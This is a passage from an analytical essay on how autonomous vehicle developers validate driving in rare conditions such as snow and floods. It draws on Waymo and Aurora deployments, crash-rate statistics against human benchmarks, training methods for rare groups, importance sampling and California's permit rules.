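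The developer could also object that the demand has no limit, since an ODD excludes infinitely many conditions and nobody can test a car's response to all of them. This is a better objection, and it does limit the demand. The developer can sort excluded conditions by how much warning they give, compared with the time it needs to get its cars off the road. Suppose clearing the fleet takes an hour. Forecasters see a hurricane coming days ahead, so the developer mostly has to prove that it can pause service in time, which includes showing who gives the order and how quickly the cars get home. A cloudburst may give ten minutes' warning, and a burst water main gives none. For these, the developer has to prove that its cars can detect the condition and carry out a fallback on the road. Snow requires both kinds of proof, because forecasters usually see it coming but sometimes miss a squall.

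With that limit, the conclusion seems right, and the San Antonio incident supports it most directly. Waymo's weather controls did not keep the car away from the flood, so its safety depended on how it behaved outside the conditions Waymo meant it to drive in. That behavior was defective in every car in the fleet.

The conclusion does not go as far as requiring worst-case validation. The developer has to show that a robotaxi will refuse to cross 60 centimeters of moving water, which no ordinary car should attempt. This is a much narrower task than showing that it can drive for hours in a storm.

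In shallower water, however, the two positions differ less. Drivers on Oak Street could still use a shallow lane, and the robotaxi was blocking one of the few that remained. To get out of their way, it would have had to tell a shallow lane from a deep one and drive through the shallow one. To include such streets in the ODD, a developer would mostly have to prove that the vehicle can do this.

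## Whether starting with common conditions neglects rare ones

Developers who begin with dry streets usually say they will get to snow and floods later. A developer could mean this and still keep postponing those conditions, because of how it trains its software, ranks hazards, chooses sensors and earns money.

### Why the hard conditions might wait

Engineers typically train driving software by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its average error on a large set of recordings, most of them from ordinary weather. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025), Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, says that snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. If snow is 0.5% of the recordings, the rest are from clear weather, and all count equally, the error per recording has to fall 199 times as much in snow as in clear weather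 to reduce the average by the same amount.

A competent developer won't weight all recordings equally. Engineers can sample the snowy ones more often, and Chen said Waymo uses AI to augment its winter data. But when Wang and colleagues trained a lidar detector on simulated weather, it did worse in real snow than the same type of detector trained on clear weather.

Exposure ratings have a similar effect, since engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate a hazard lower if it arises in less than 1% of operating time. Snow could exceed 1% in Denver but fall far below it across a company's whole fleet, so the rating depends on which vehicles' hours the developer counts.

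Hardware is harder to change later than software. A company that picks its sensors for Phoenix can leave out heaters and wipers, then need them in its first cold city. Waymo's fifth-generation system could handle cold and light snow, according to Chen, but the company engineered the sixth generation for severe winters, with stronger heaters and tiny wipers for the rooftop lidar. Such a change would be harder for Tesla, which has millions of camera-only cars on the road. Koopman told Hawkins that cameras would have a lot of trouble with blowing snow.

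Money may be the strongest reason for a company to neglect rare conditions. Suppose a robotaxi company parks its cars on 30 snowy days a year in one city and so loses about 8% of that city's fares. Teaching the cars to drive in snow would recover the 8%, whereas opening in a warm city of the same size would add 100%. A company that ranked its projects by revenue alone would keep opening in warm cities until none were left. Driving in snow is worth more where winter is long, or where riders give up on a service that they can't rely on in January. Rival ride-hailing companies with human drivers operate in all weather, and Chen wants people to be able to use Waymo's cars for more than "eight or nine or ten months out of the year".

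### An update that lowers the average

The same software update can make a fleet safer on average and more dangerous in snow. Suppose a fleet drives 98% of its miles in clear weather, where it has 2 crashes per million miles, and 2% in snow, where it has 20. Its average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 20, or 2.36 crashes per million miles. An update then halves the crash rate in clear weather and doubles it in snow, perhaps because the cars now rely more on lane markings. The new average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40, or 1.78, about 25% lower.

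Over 100 million miles, the update prevents 98 crashes in clear weather and causes 40 more in snow. That net reduction of 58 crashes is a reasonable case for installing it if only the total matters. But the people it protects are mostly not the people it puts at greater risk. In a city where 10% of the miles are snowy, the same update raises the average from 3.8 to 4.9 crashes per million miles. It increases crashes wherever more than about 4.8% of miles are snowy.

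Supporters of deployment-scoped validation can reasonably reply that if a developer approved a particular configuration for a particular deployment, as Waymo does, it would calculate the average for the snowy city separately and reject the update there.

The answer works less well in a city where the ODD excludes snow. Suppose only 0.1% of the fleet's miles there happen in squalls that nobody forecast. The update cuts the average from about 2.02 crashes per million miles to 1.04, even though it doubles the rate in snow from 20 to 40. Installing it is probably right, given how rarely the cars meet snow. But the cars will handle the next squall worse, and if the company later wants to lift the snow limit, it will have to start from the higher crash rate. Cars can therefore get worse in an excluded condition while their developer works on other conditions, unless somebody keeps testing them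 in it.

### Minimizing the worst group's risk

Ordinary training minimizes the average risk, which is the sum of p × R over groups of conditions, where p is a group's share of the data and R is the risk in that group. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the largest R. This objective doesn't depend on p, so snow counts as much at 0.1% of miles as at 10%.

In practice, engineers do this by changing the weights during training. They might start by giving clear weather and snow a weight of one half each. After each round, they multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the software's current error in that group and η is a small number that sets how fast the weights move, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If η is 0.05 and the crash rates of 2 and 20 stand in for the errors, the factors are 1.11 and 2.72, and snow's weight rises from 50% to 71%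 in one round. If the software improves in snow until it does worse in clear weather, the weight shifts back toward clear weather.

This can make the software less safe in common conditions. Suppose the engineers use group DRO to train a third version of the software, which drives so cautiously that it crashes more often in clear weather, for example because other drivers rear-end it. The table gives crashes per million miles, except in the last column.

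| Version | Clear weather | Snow | Average | Crashes in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 20 | 2.36 | 236 |
| Update | 1 | 40 | 1.78 | 178 |
| Trained for the worst group | 3 | 8 | 3.10 | 310 |

A developer that minimizes average risk picks the update, while one that minimizes the worst group's risk picks the version trained to do that. That version has 64 fewer crashes in snow than the update but 196 more in clear weather, which is a lot of extra harm to make 2% of the miles safer. Some crashes on ice are also unavoidable, and group DRO doesn't account for this, so engineers may keep giving snow most of the weight long after progress there has stopped.

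A compromise is to set a maximum crash rate for each group and choose the version with the lowest average among those that stay under every maximum. If the developer set the limits at human drivers' crash rates, and these were 4 per million miles in clear weather and 25 in snow, the update would fail. The other two versions would pass, and the developer would keep the current one. This is probably the most defensible of the three rules, since it protects people in snow without always putting their safety ahead of everyone else's.

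Tests of group DRO on simpler tasks suggest that improving performance in rare conditions can lower average performance only slightly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained software to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. They placed 95% of the waterbirds in front of water, so waterbirds in front of land were a rare condition, roughly comparable to snow. Group DRO failed when applied naively, because a large neural network can memorize its training examples until its error is close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. When the researchers also limited memorization, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found that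 training on a balanced mix of the groups worked about as well.

That is encouraging for developers, who may need only extra recordings of snow and a rule for sampling them more often. But both papers are about classifying pictures and text, whereas a car also has to slow down and choose a path. Neither paper shows how much clear-weather safety a developer would give up.

Someone also has to name the groups. A developer that trains for clear weather, rain and snow gives its cars no extra practice on flooded streets. Changes are harder to notice in smaller groups. If the update doubles a rate of 20 crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 50,000 miles in snow would be expected to have one crash before the update and two after it, so the developer would have to find the increase in tests rather than on the road.

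### Aurora's four releases

Aurora is based in Pittsburgh, where it snows, but put its first driverless trucks on the road in Texas. It issued four software releases between that launch and February 2026, according to *Aurora expands driverless truck operations across the Sun Belt* (Awan, 2026).

| Release | What it added |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas to Houston, by day |
| July 2025 | Driving at night |
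| By October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, including dust storms |
| February 2026 | Fort Worth to Phoenix, and rain, fog and heavy wind |

This is fairly quick progress, and Aurora had good reason to hurry. According to Awan, weather of all types limited its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. If the trucks stood idle for all of that time, removing every weather limit would let each one run two-thirds more hours. Aurora also lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*.

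Aurora released night driving before driving in rain and heavy wind. A limit on night driving is about the easiest one to enforce because sunset is predictable, while a storm can catch a truck halfway to Houston. If Aurora had ranked the conditions by how dangerous it is to be caught in them unprepared, rain would have come first. The order is consistent with ranking them by how many hours of work each would open up, or by which one was ready soonest. The release for rain and heavy wind came a couple of weeks late, according to Trucking Dive.

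Trucking Dive reports that a recent route expansion required Aurora to validate its system against fast-moving dust. In a dust storm, the truck slows down and, if necessary, pulls over or leaves the highway, so validation for dust partly means checking how the truck interrupts its trip.

Awan doesn't say how heavy the newly permitted rain can be, which matters because Aurora's published limits at launch already allowed light to medium rain. The list of additions doesn't include snow or ice, and in 2022 Aurora gave an icy road as its example of a known, unsafe condition. Aurora planned to expand to Laredo, Phoenix and Atlanta, all in the South. As of February 2026 a person still rode in the cab, and Aurora planned to start running without one in the second quarter.

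Aurora did take on harder conditions within ten months, but they were the ones that kept it from hauling more freight in the places it had already chosen.

### Waymo's long winter program

Waymo began working on snow much earlier than it had to. In 2012, when it was still a project inside Google, it tested modified Lexus cars on public roads around Lake Tahoe, and it took its minivans there in 2017 (Fortune, 2017). It later tested in Michigan. But it first carried paying passengers in Phoenix, and in September 2025 its five cities were Phoenix, Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

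In July 2025, Waymo's David Margines told officials in Boston that the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025). That October, Waymo reported tens of thousands of miles in snow, from upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. These were equal to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles it had driven by then. The comparison is a little unfair, because the snow miles were practice, driven when Waymo had not approved driving in snow without a person on board. Even 20,000 miles would be about a thousand times the length of the Canadian winter drives that Waslander and colleagues released to other researchers.

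Waymo chose Denver as one of its first snowy cities and sent cars there in September 2025. Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* reported that Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. It hardly snowed, so the dozen cars mapping the city, with employees in the driver's seat, got little practice in snow. Waymo replied that the whole fleet benefits from what each car learns, including in snowstorms in Minneapolis.

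That is true of how to steer on slush, but less true of where Denver's plows go first or where a passenger can get out beside a snowbank. Waymo was still working on both kinds of problem in March 2026, when it told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow". That month it also released videos of its cars in snow in Denver, Detroit, New York and elsewhere. The street in the Philadelphia clip was lightly dusted and freshly plowed, and PhillyVoice found the conditions tougher in some of the other cities. Because Waymo chose which videos to release, they show that its cars can sometimes handle such streets, but not how often they fail.

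Waymo began offering public rides in Denver on September 1, 2026, with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). It opened in San Diego and Tampa at the same time, bringing its total to 14 cities, up from 11 in late August. The Denver fleet uses the Ojai, a minivan-like electric car with heated sensors and cleaning equipment that Waymo intends for snow and ice.

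### What the cars do when it snows

According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver, gets under five. TNW adds that Waymo did not say whether its cars will drive in snow. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) doesn't mention weather.

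In October 2025, Waymo promised to expand with "clear guidelines" about when its cars will operate in local conditions, but it doesn't appear to have published Denver's. Chen told Andrew Hawkins that the company may pause service if roads become unsafe and most people are staying home, and that a light snow that stops one city would barely slow another. Waymo has also said, according to TNW, that its cars come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate. Most likely, the cars drive in light snow and Waymo pauses service in heavy snow. But this is a guess, and nobody outside the company can say how many inches, or what rate of snowfall, separates the two.

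Someone planning a January commute in Denver needs to know how much snow Waymo's cars can drive in, and so does anyone judging Waymo's safety case. If the limit is a light dusting, Waymo has launched in a mostly dry city with an unusual number of ODD exits. If it is six inches on an unplowed side street, Waymo has done something no one could have predicted from a warm-weather record.

Waymo planned to open in Denver early in 2026, during the snow season, but opened at the end of summer. It has not attributed the delay to the dry winter. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars began driving downtown without anyone at the wheel in early October. The company has been no more specific about snow there than in Denver. If this winter is normal, service in both cities should show within a few months how the cars handle snow.

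### Progress, or a choice of easy places

Starting with common conditions neglects rare ones to some extent, and the extent differs by condition. Waymo first carried passengers in a snowy city 14 years after its first tests in snow, and all of the 270 million driverless miles it had counted by the end of June 2026 came before that opening. Two of the three cities it opened in September 2026 have very mild winters. Most of this record is what one would expect if the company kept choosing easy places.

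Someone who expected Waymo to neglect winter would not have predicted its moves into Denver and Detroit, or its new sensors. Waymo could have kept adding Sun Belt cities for years. Instead it built hardware for winter and took it to places with hard winters, and by November 2025 it was preparing for heavier snow in Minneapolis (Waymo, 2025). It is unclear whether a company that had started in Detroit would have been ready for winter sooner. It would have had more snow to learn from, but probably much less money.

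Snow may be a misleading test of the critics' worry, however, because it is rare in Waymo's data mainly as a result of where the company chose to drive. In Detroit it is ordinary. Millions of potential customers live with snow, so a growing company will eventually have to handle it. But flooded 40 mph roads, grass fires beside highways and citywide blackouts are uncommon everywhere, so handling them wouldn't bring in many more fares in any city.

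The critics have the stronger argument about those conditions. Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles, including plenty in rain, when one of its cars slowed for floodwater in San Antonio and then drove into it. Experience with lighter rain had not led the company to address floods, and it acted on the problem after an accident exposed it. Floods in San Antonio were foreseeable, so a developer that had started from a list of severe but foreseeable conditions would at least have had a reason to ask what its cars do when the water is too deep.

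## How much crash data can show about rare conditions

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the company's page of crash statistics. That is enough to compare them with human drivers on many kinds of crash. It is much less informative about snow and floods, because only a tiny share of those miles were driven in such conditions.

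### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without an event such as a death. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of seeing no events is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, the robotaxi's developer needed 3,000 heavy-rain tests without a failure to support a target of one failure in 1,000.

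In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone.

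The US death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so the requirement is now about 273 million miles. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but the rule of three requires that nobody died, and Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The rule also assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo kept changing its software and opening new areas. In *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), Waymo concedes that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

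The national death rate is also a rough benchmark for city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. But at the average human rate, a fleet would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time.

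Suppose that 1% of a fleet's miles are in snow. The fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles in total to collect 273 million in snow. Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added roughly 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, 27 billion miles would take more than 130 years. If human drivers died twice as often per mile in snow as in other weather, half that distance would be enough, but it would still take more than 65 years.

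For floods, a developer would do better to count encounters than miles. A fleet that met 100 impassable floods and handled every one correctly could still have an underlying failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Crashes that injure someone are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison with human drivers much sooner. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers, 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (95% confidence interval 78% to 100%).

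The researchers matched the human benchmark to the places where Waymo drives. They used state crash and mileage records for surface streets in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix let them match the hour and the day of the week too. This matters because human drivers crash far more often between midnight and 4 a.m., when robotaxis do a lot of their driving. On weekends, the human crash rate in those hours was 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. Human drivers who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver there.

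The reweighting follows a formula from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. It divides driving into slices, such as small areas of a city, and calculates

benchmark = Σ(mₛ × λₛ) / Σmₛ

where mₛ is the fleet's mileage in a slice and λₛ is the human crash rate there. If a fleet drives 80% of its miles downtown, where people have 5 crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they have 2, its benchmark is 4.4, however rarely other people drive downtown.

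Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo has since updated the results, and the table shows crashes with injuries through June 2026 for four of the types.

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
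|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The last row includes many crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

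Waymo's researchers have a stake in the outcome, but people outside the company have reached similar results. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the written accounts of 736 crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars also generated 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

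Driverless cars have better injury figures partly because many of them are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes, and that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of this gap. The reduction in injuries is still a benefit, but better driving explains only part of it.

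Crash rates from small samples are also unreliable. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes in roughly half a million miles. By June 2026, after 21 million miles there, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The two studies count different crashes, but the earlier result shows that a short record is weak evidence, and every company's record in snow is short.

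### A fleet that stays home in snow

None of these comparisons were matched for weather. Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor the human ones include snow. Leaving snow out of both is fair, but it means the 82% reduction isn't evidence about snow.

In a snowy city, the comparison with human drivers could become unfair if robotaxis don't drive in snow. Suppose human drivers there average 3 crashes per million miles overall and 20 per million in snow, which makes up 2% of their miles. Snow accounts for 0.4 of the 3 crashes, so their rate in other weather is 2.6/0.98, or about 2.65. A robotaxi fleet that didn't operate in snow and otherwise drove exactly as well as people would also have 2.65 crashes per million miles, which would look like a 12% reduction if the comparison weren't matched for weather. A fleet with 2.8 would appear 7% safer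 than human drivers even though it crashed more often than they do in the same weather.

The error is too small to account for Waymo's results. Even if its benchmark had been inflated this much, an 82% reduction would shrink only to about 80%. But the error grows with the share of human miles driven in snow. If that share were 10%, at the same crash rates, a fleet that didn't operate in snow would appear 40% safer than human drivers without driving any better than they do.

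Chen and colleagues' formula could fix this by treating snow as a slice, and they name weather as a factor that researchers should try to match. But that requires a human crash rate for snow. Police record the weather at a crash, but the mileage data are annual averages, so nobody knows how many miles people drove in snow. Combining hourly traffic volumes, like those from Inrix, with hourly weather records might solve the problem.

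Teoh and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with rain. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. If 5% of Waymo's 50 million miles were wet, two crashes would be 0.8 per million wet miles, far below the human average of 4.06 in all weather. If Waymo had mostly kept its cars off wet roads and only 0.5% of the miles were wet, the same two crashes would be 8 per million. Waymo presumably knows its mileage in rain, and publishing it would show which estimate is closer. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon and Kusano and their colleagues ask developers to release more detailed mileage data.

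### Human drivers in rain, snow and fog

The figure of 20 crashes per million miles in snow is probably too high for ordinary snow. Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled decades of studies and found that snow raised the crash rate by 84% on average and the injury rate by 75%. For rain, the increases were 71% and 49%. If human drivers crash 84% more often in snow and 2% of their miles are snowy, a fleet that avoids snow gains an advantage of less than 2% when crash rates are compared without matching for weather. If 10% of their miles are snowy, the advantage is about 8%. So the bias from avoiding snow is modest, and the lack of evidence about snow is a bigger problem.

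Eisenberg and Warner (2005) linked US crash records to daily weather and found that snowy days had 7% fewer fatal crashes than dry days, but 23% more crashes with nonfatal injuries and 45% more with only property damage. People drive less and more slowly in snow, which probably explains much of this. The first snowy day of the year had 14% more fatal crashes than later ones.

Data on fog are more limited. Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2011) found that crashes in fog or smoke in Florida tended to cause worse injuries and involve more vehicles than crashes in clear air, but this finding doesn't measure crash risk per mile. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) estimates the risk in adverse weather at 1.8 times the baseline, and at 3.8 times when it is also dark, but it has the same weakness because both figures come from a national sample that contains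 only crashes.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a fair comparison in snow would take. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If snow raises that by 75%, to 6.6, then by the rule of three robotaxis would need about 450,000 snowy miles without an injury crash to show that they match human drivers on injuries. With one injury crash, they would need about 720,000. Fifty robotaxis that each drove 150 miles on 30 snowy days would cover 225,000 miles in a winter, so the comparison would take two winters without an injury crash, or a little over three with one.

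The cars would have to drive in the same snow as everyone else, though. If the developer paused service in the heaviest storms, its snowy miles would be easier than the human ones, and the two would again be poorly matched. Waymo's good results on single-vehicle crashes may also carry over poorly to snow, since they come from roads where its cars seldom slide. Because snow changes the ratio of deaths to injuries, a developer could not assume that its cars had reduced both equally.

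### Making rare events common

Engineers can also make a rare event, such as heavy rain, happen more often in a simulator than it does on the road, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Suppose that in one snowy encounter in 10,000, a robotaxi's sensors miss a stopped car, and that half of those misses end in a crash. The crash rate is then one in 20,000, so engineers would need about 2 million ordinary simulated encounters to see 100 crashes. If they force the miss to happen in half of the tests, they need only 400 tests to see about 100 crashes. They then give each crash a weight of 1/5,000, which is the real miss rate (1/10,000) divided by the miss rate in the tests (1/2). Multiplying 100 crashes by 1/5,000 and dividing by 400 tests gives the same crash rate of one in 20,000.

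In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to behave like ordinary traffic most of the time but to make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in, when it was most likely to reveal a weakness in the automated car being tested. Because most driving is uneventful, they trained the algorithm only on the critical moments. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At that rate, a test that would otherwise take 27 billion miles would take between 270,000 and 27 million.

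As with adaptive stress testing, the result depends on the probabilities that engineers put in. Feng and colleagues could take theirs from recordings of normal human driving, but a developer who wanted to test for snow would need similar recordings of driving in snow. If the sensors in the example missed a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate would be ten times the estimate, and running more tests would not reveal the error.

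Engineers who use importance sampling can also overlook failures they didn't think to make common in their tests. Suppose a different fault causes a crash in one of every 10,000 encounters in which the sensors work. This fault would triple the true crash rate, but there is a 98% chance that it would cause no crashes in the 200 tests without a forced miss.

The simulator must also behave like the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 107 studies that compared simulated and real sensor data or perception, but only 34 that compared safety outcomes. Recorded images can show whether a detector works on simulated snow. To test a whole driving system, engineers also need evidence of how its commands move the car, including how it slides in snow, and how that movement changes what its sensors detect next. Even simulated images can compare poorly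 with real ones, as Wang and colleagues' simulated fog did.

### The cost of waiting

If test driving cannot prove that a vehicle is safe before deployment, a regulator has to either accept weaker evidence or wait. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that Waymo cites, estimated how waiting would affect road deaths. It compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures considered, and in some it saved more than half a million over several decades.

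The result depends on how the cars improve after release. An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. If self-driving cars took over 10% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they were 75% safer, they would save about 2,750. Waiting ten years for the better cars would mean about 3,700 more deaths. But if the early cars never improved, the better ones would make up the difference in about a year and a half. Early release saves more lives in the long run only if it doesn't slow the cars' improvement, and Kalra and Groves assume that cars keep getting safer after release.

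That assumption is reasonable for dry streets, where a growing fleet keeps collecting data. It is weaker for snow, because driving in Phoenix provides little data about snow. The model also uses an average death rate, so it can't show whether some conditions are getting worse while the average improves. Still, supporters of deployment-scoped validation can fairly use the model. A developer that excludes snow can save lives in all other weather while it works on snow, and those lives would be lost if a regulator required proof in snow first.

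Supporters of worst-case validation can answer that a bad crash may stop the whole program. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to shut down Uber's self-driving program, and another to shut down Cruise's. In the example above, if a fatal failure in a snowstorm took cars that were 75% safer off the road for two years, about 5,500 more people would die. The developer also has to know its cars are 10% safer before releasing them, and by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, test driving can't show a 10% reduction in deaths.

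### Where the riders go during a pause

When a robotaxi fleet pauses for a storm, riders who still travel use human drivers, and any crashes they have count toward the human benchmark instead of the fleet's record.

Suppose a fleet that would have carried riders 50,000 miles on a snowy day is paused, and human drivers cover 70% of those miles instead. At 6.6 injury crashes per million miles, those 35,000 miles would produce about 0.23 injury crashes. The robotaxis would have produced the same number over the full 50,000 miles if their rate in snow were about 4.6 per million. The pause would reduce injury crashes if the robotaxis' rate were higher than that and increase them if it were lower.

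Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in their present cities, so they would have to become about seven times worse in snow before a pause made people safer. Human drivers become less than twice as bad in snow. A company that pauses in light snow therefore shouldn't assume that pausing is safer for its riders. But this doesn't show that Waymo should keep driving through snowstorms, because no outsider knows how much worse its cars get, and a self-driving car that drives into deep water can be in far more danger than a human driver who turns around.

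The harm from pauses that turn out to be unnecessary is clearer. If a developer pauses at a 2% chance of a flood, 49 of every 50 pauses would be unnecessary. On each of those days, human drivers covering the robotaxis' 35,000 miles would have about 0.13 injury crashes, compared with about 0.03 for the robotaxis. Over 49 pauses, that is nearly five extra injury crashes, which the developer should weigh against the harm that the fiftieth pause prevents.

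The result depends on who does the driving. Many riders would switch to human ride-hailing drivers, who may be more careful than the average driver, though Waymo says no public data exist on their crash rates. If they crashed half as often as average, the 49 pauses would add fewer than two injury crashes. The share of riders who travel anyway also varies by storm. It was probably low on November 23, when San Francisco officials asked people to avoid nonessential trips, and higher when Waymo paused for storms that never arrived.

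## Who sets the limits and what regulators ask to be proved

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo chose narrower limits as an interim remedy and then reported them to NHTSA. Most rules for driverless vehicles work similarly, in that the developer proposes the conditions and the regulator judges the vehicle within them. But regulators differ a good deal in how closely they check those conditions, and in November 2026 California overruled Waymo's.

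### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages, first for testing with a human driver, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial deployment. It revised its rules in April 2026 to allow heavy driverless trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

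In California, a manufacturer that wants a deployment permit must disclose the vehicle's ODD. Since 2018, it has also had to declare the common conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive itself reliably. The regulations give snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. The manufacturer must describe what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD or meets one of those conditions, and must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself in areas outside the ODD. A geofence makes it easy to keep the vehicle from driving itself outside its area, but no manufacturer can guarantee that its vehicle will never be caught in snow.

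The California DMV also requires an applicant to have tested for at least 50,000 miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before applying to deploy. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total across both testing stages at 100,000 miles for light vehicles and 1 million for heavy trucks.

These totals are weak evidence about rare conditions. In the heavy-rain example, the robotaxi drove 0.3% of its miles in heavy rain on the faster roads and met a dangerous situation every 500 such miles. Over 100,000 total miles, it would drive 300 miles in those conditions and more likely than not meet no dangerous situation. A truck that drove a million miles with the same share in heavy rain would meet about six.

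At least 200,000 of the million miles required for a truck must be driven in California. Miles from other states count only if the developer drove them in an ODD comparable to California's and can supply equivalent safety data, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The permit rule therefore ties validation to the conditions of deployment. Aurora's miles on dry Texas freeways could plausibly support an application for the Central Valley, but they would be weak evidence for a mountain pass in January.

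Besides the mileage, applicants must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, which the DMV will review, possibly with outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Reviewers could ask how the car recognizes snow and where it stops. How well the review works depends on whether they know enough to challenge the developer's answers.

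Manufacturers must also obtain a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of operation. Covington notes that each modification brings further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. This gives the DMV a say when a developer widens its ODD, but it also raises the cost of widening in small steps, which supporters of deployment-scoped validation recommend. A developer might respond by asking for a broad ODD at the start, before it has much evidence from the harder conditions.

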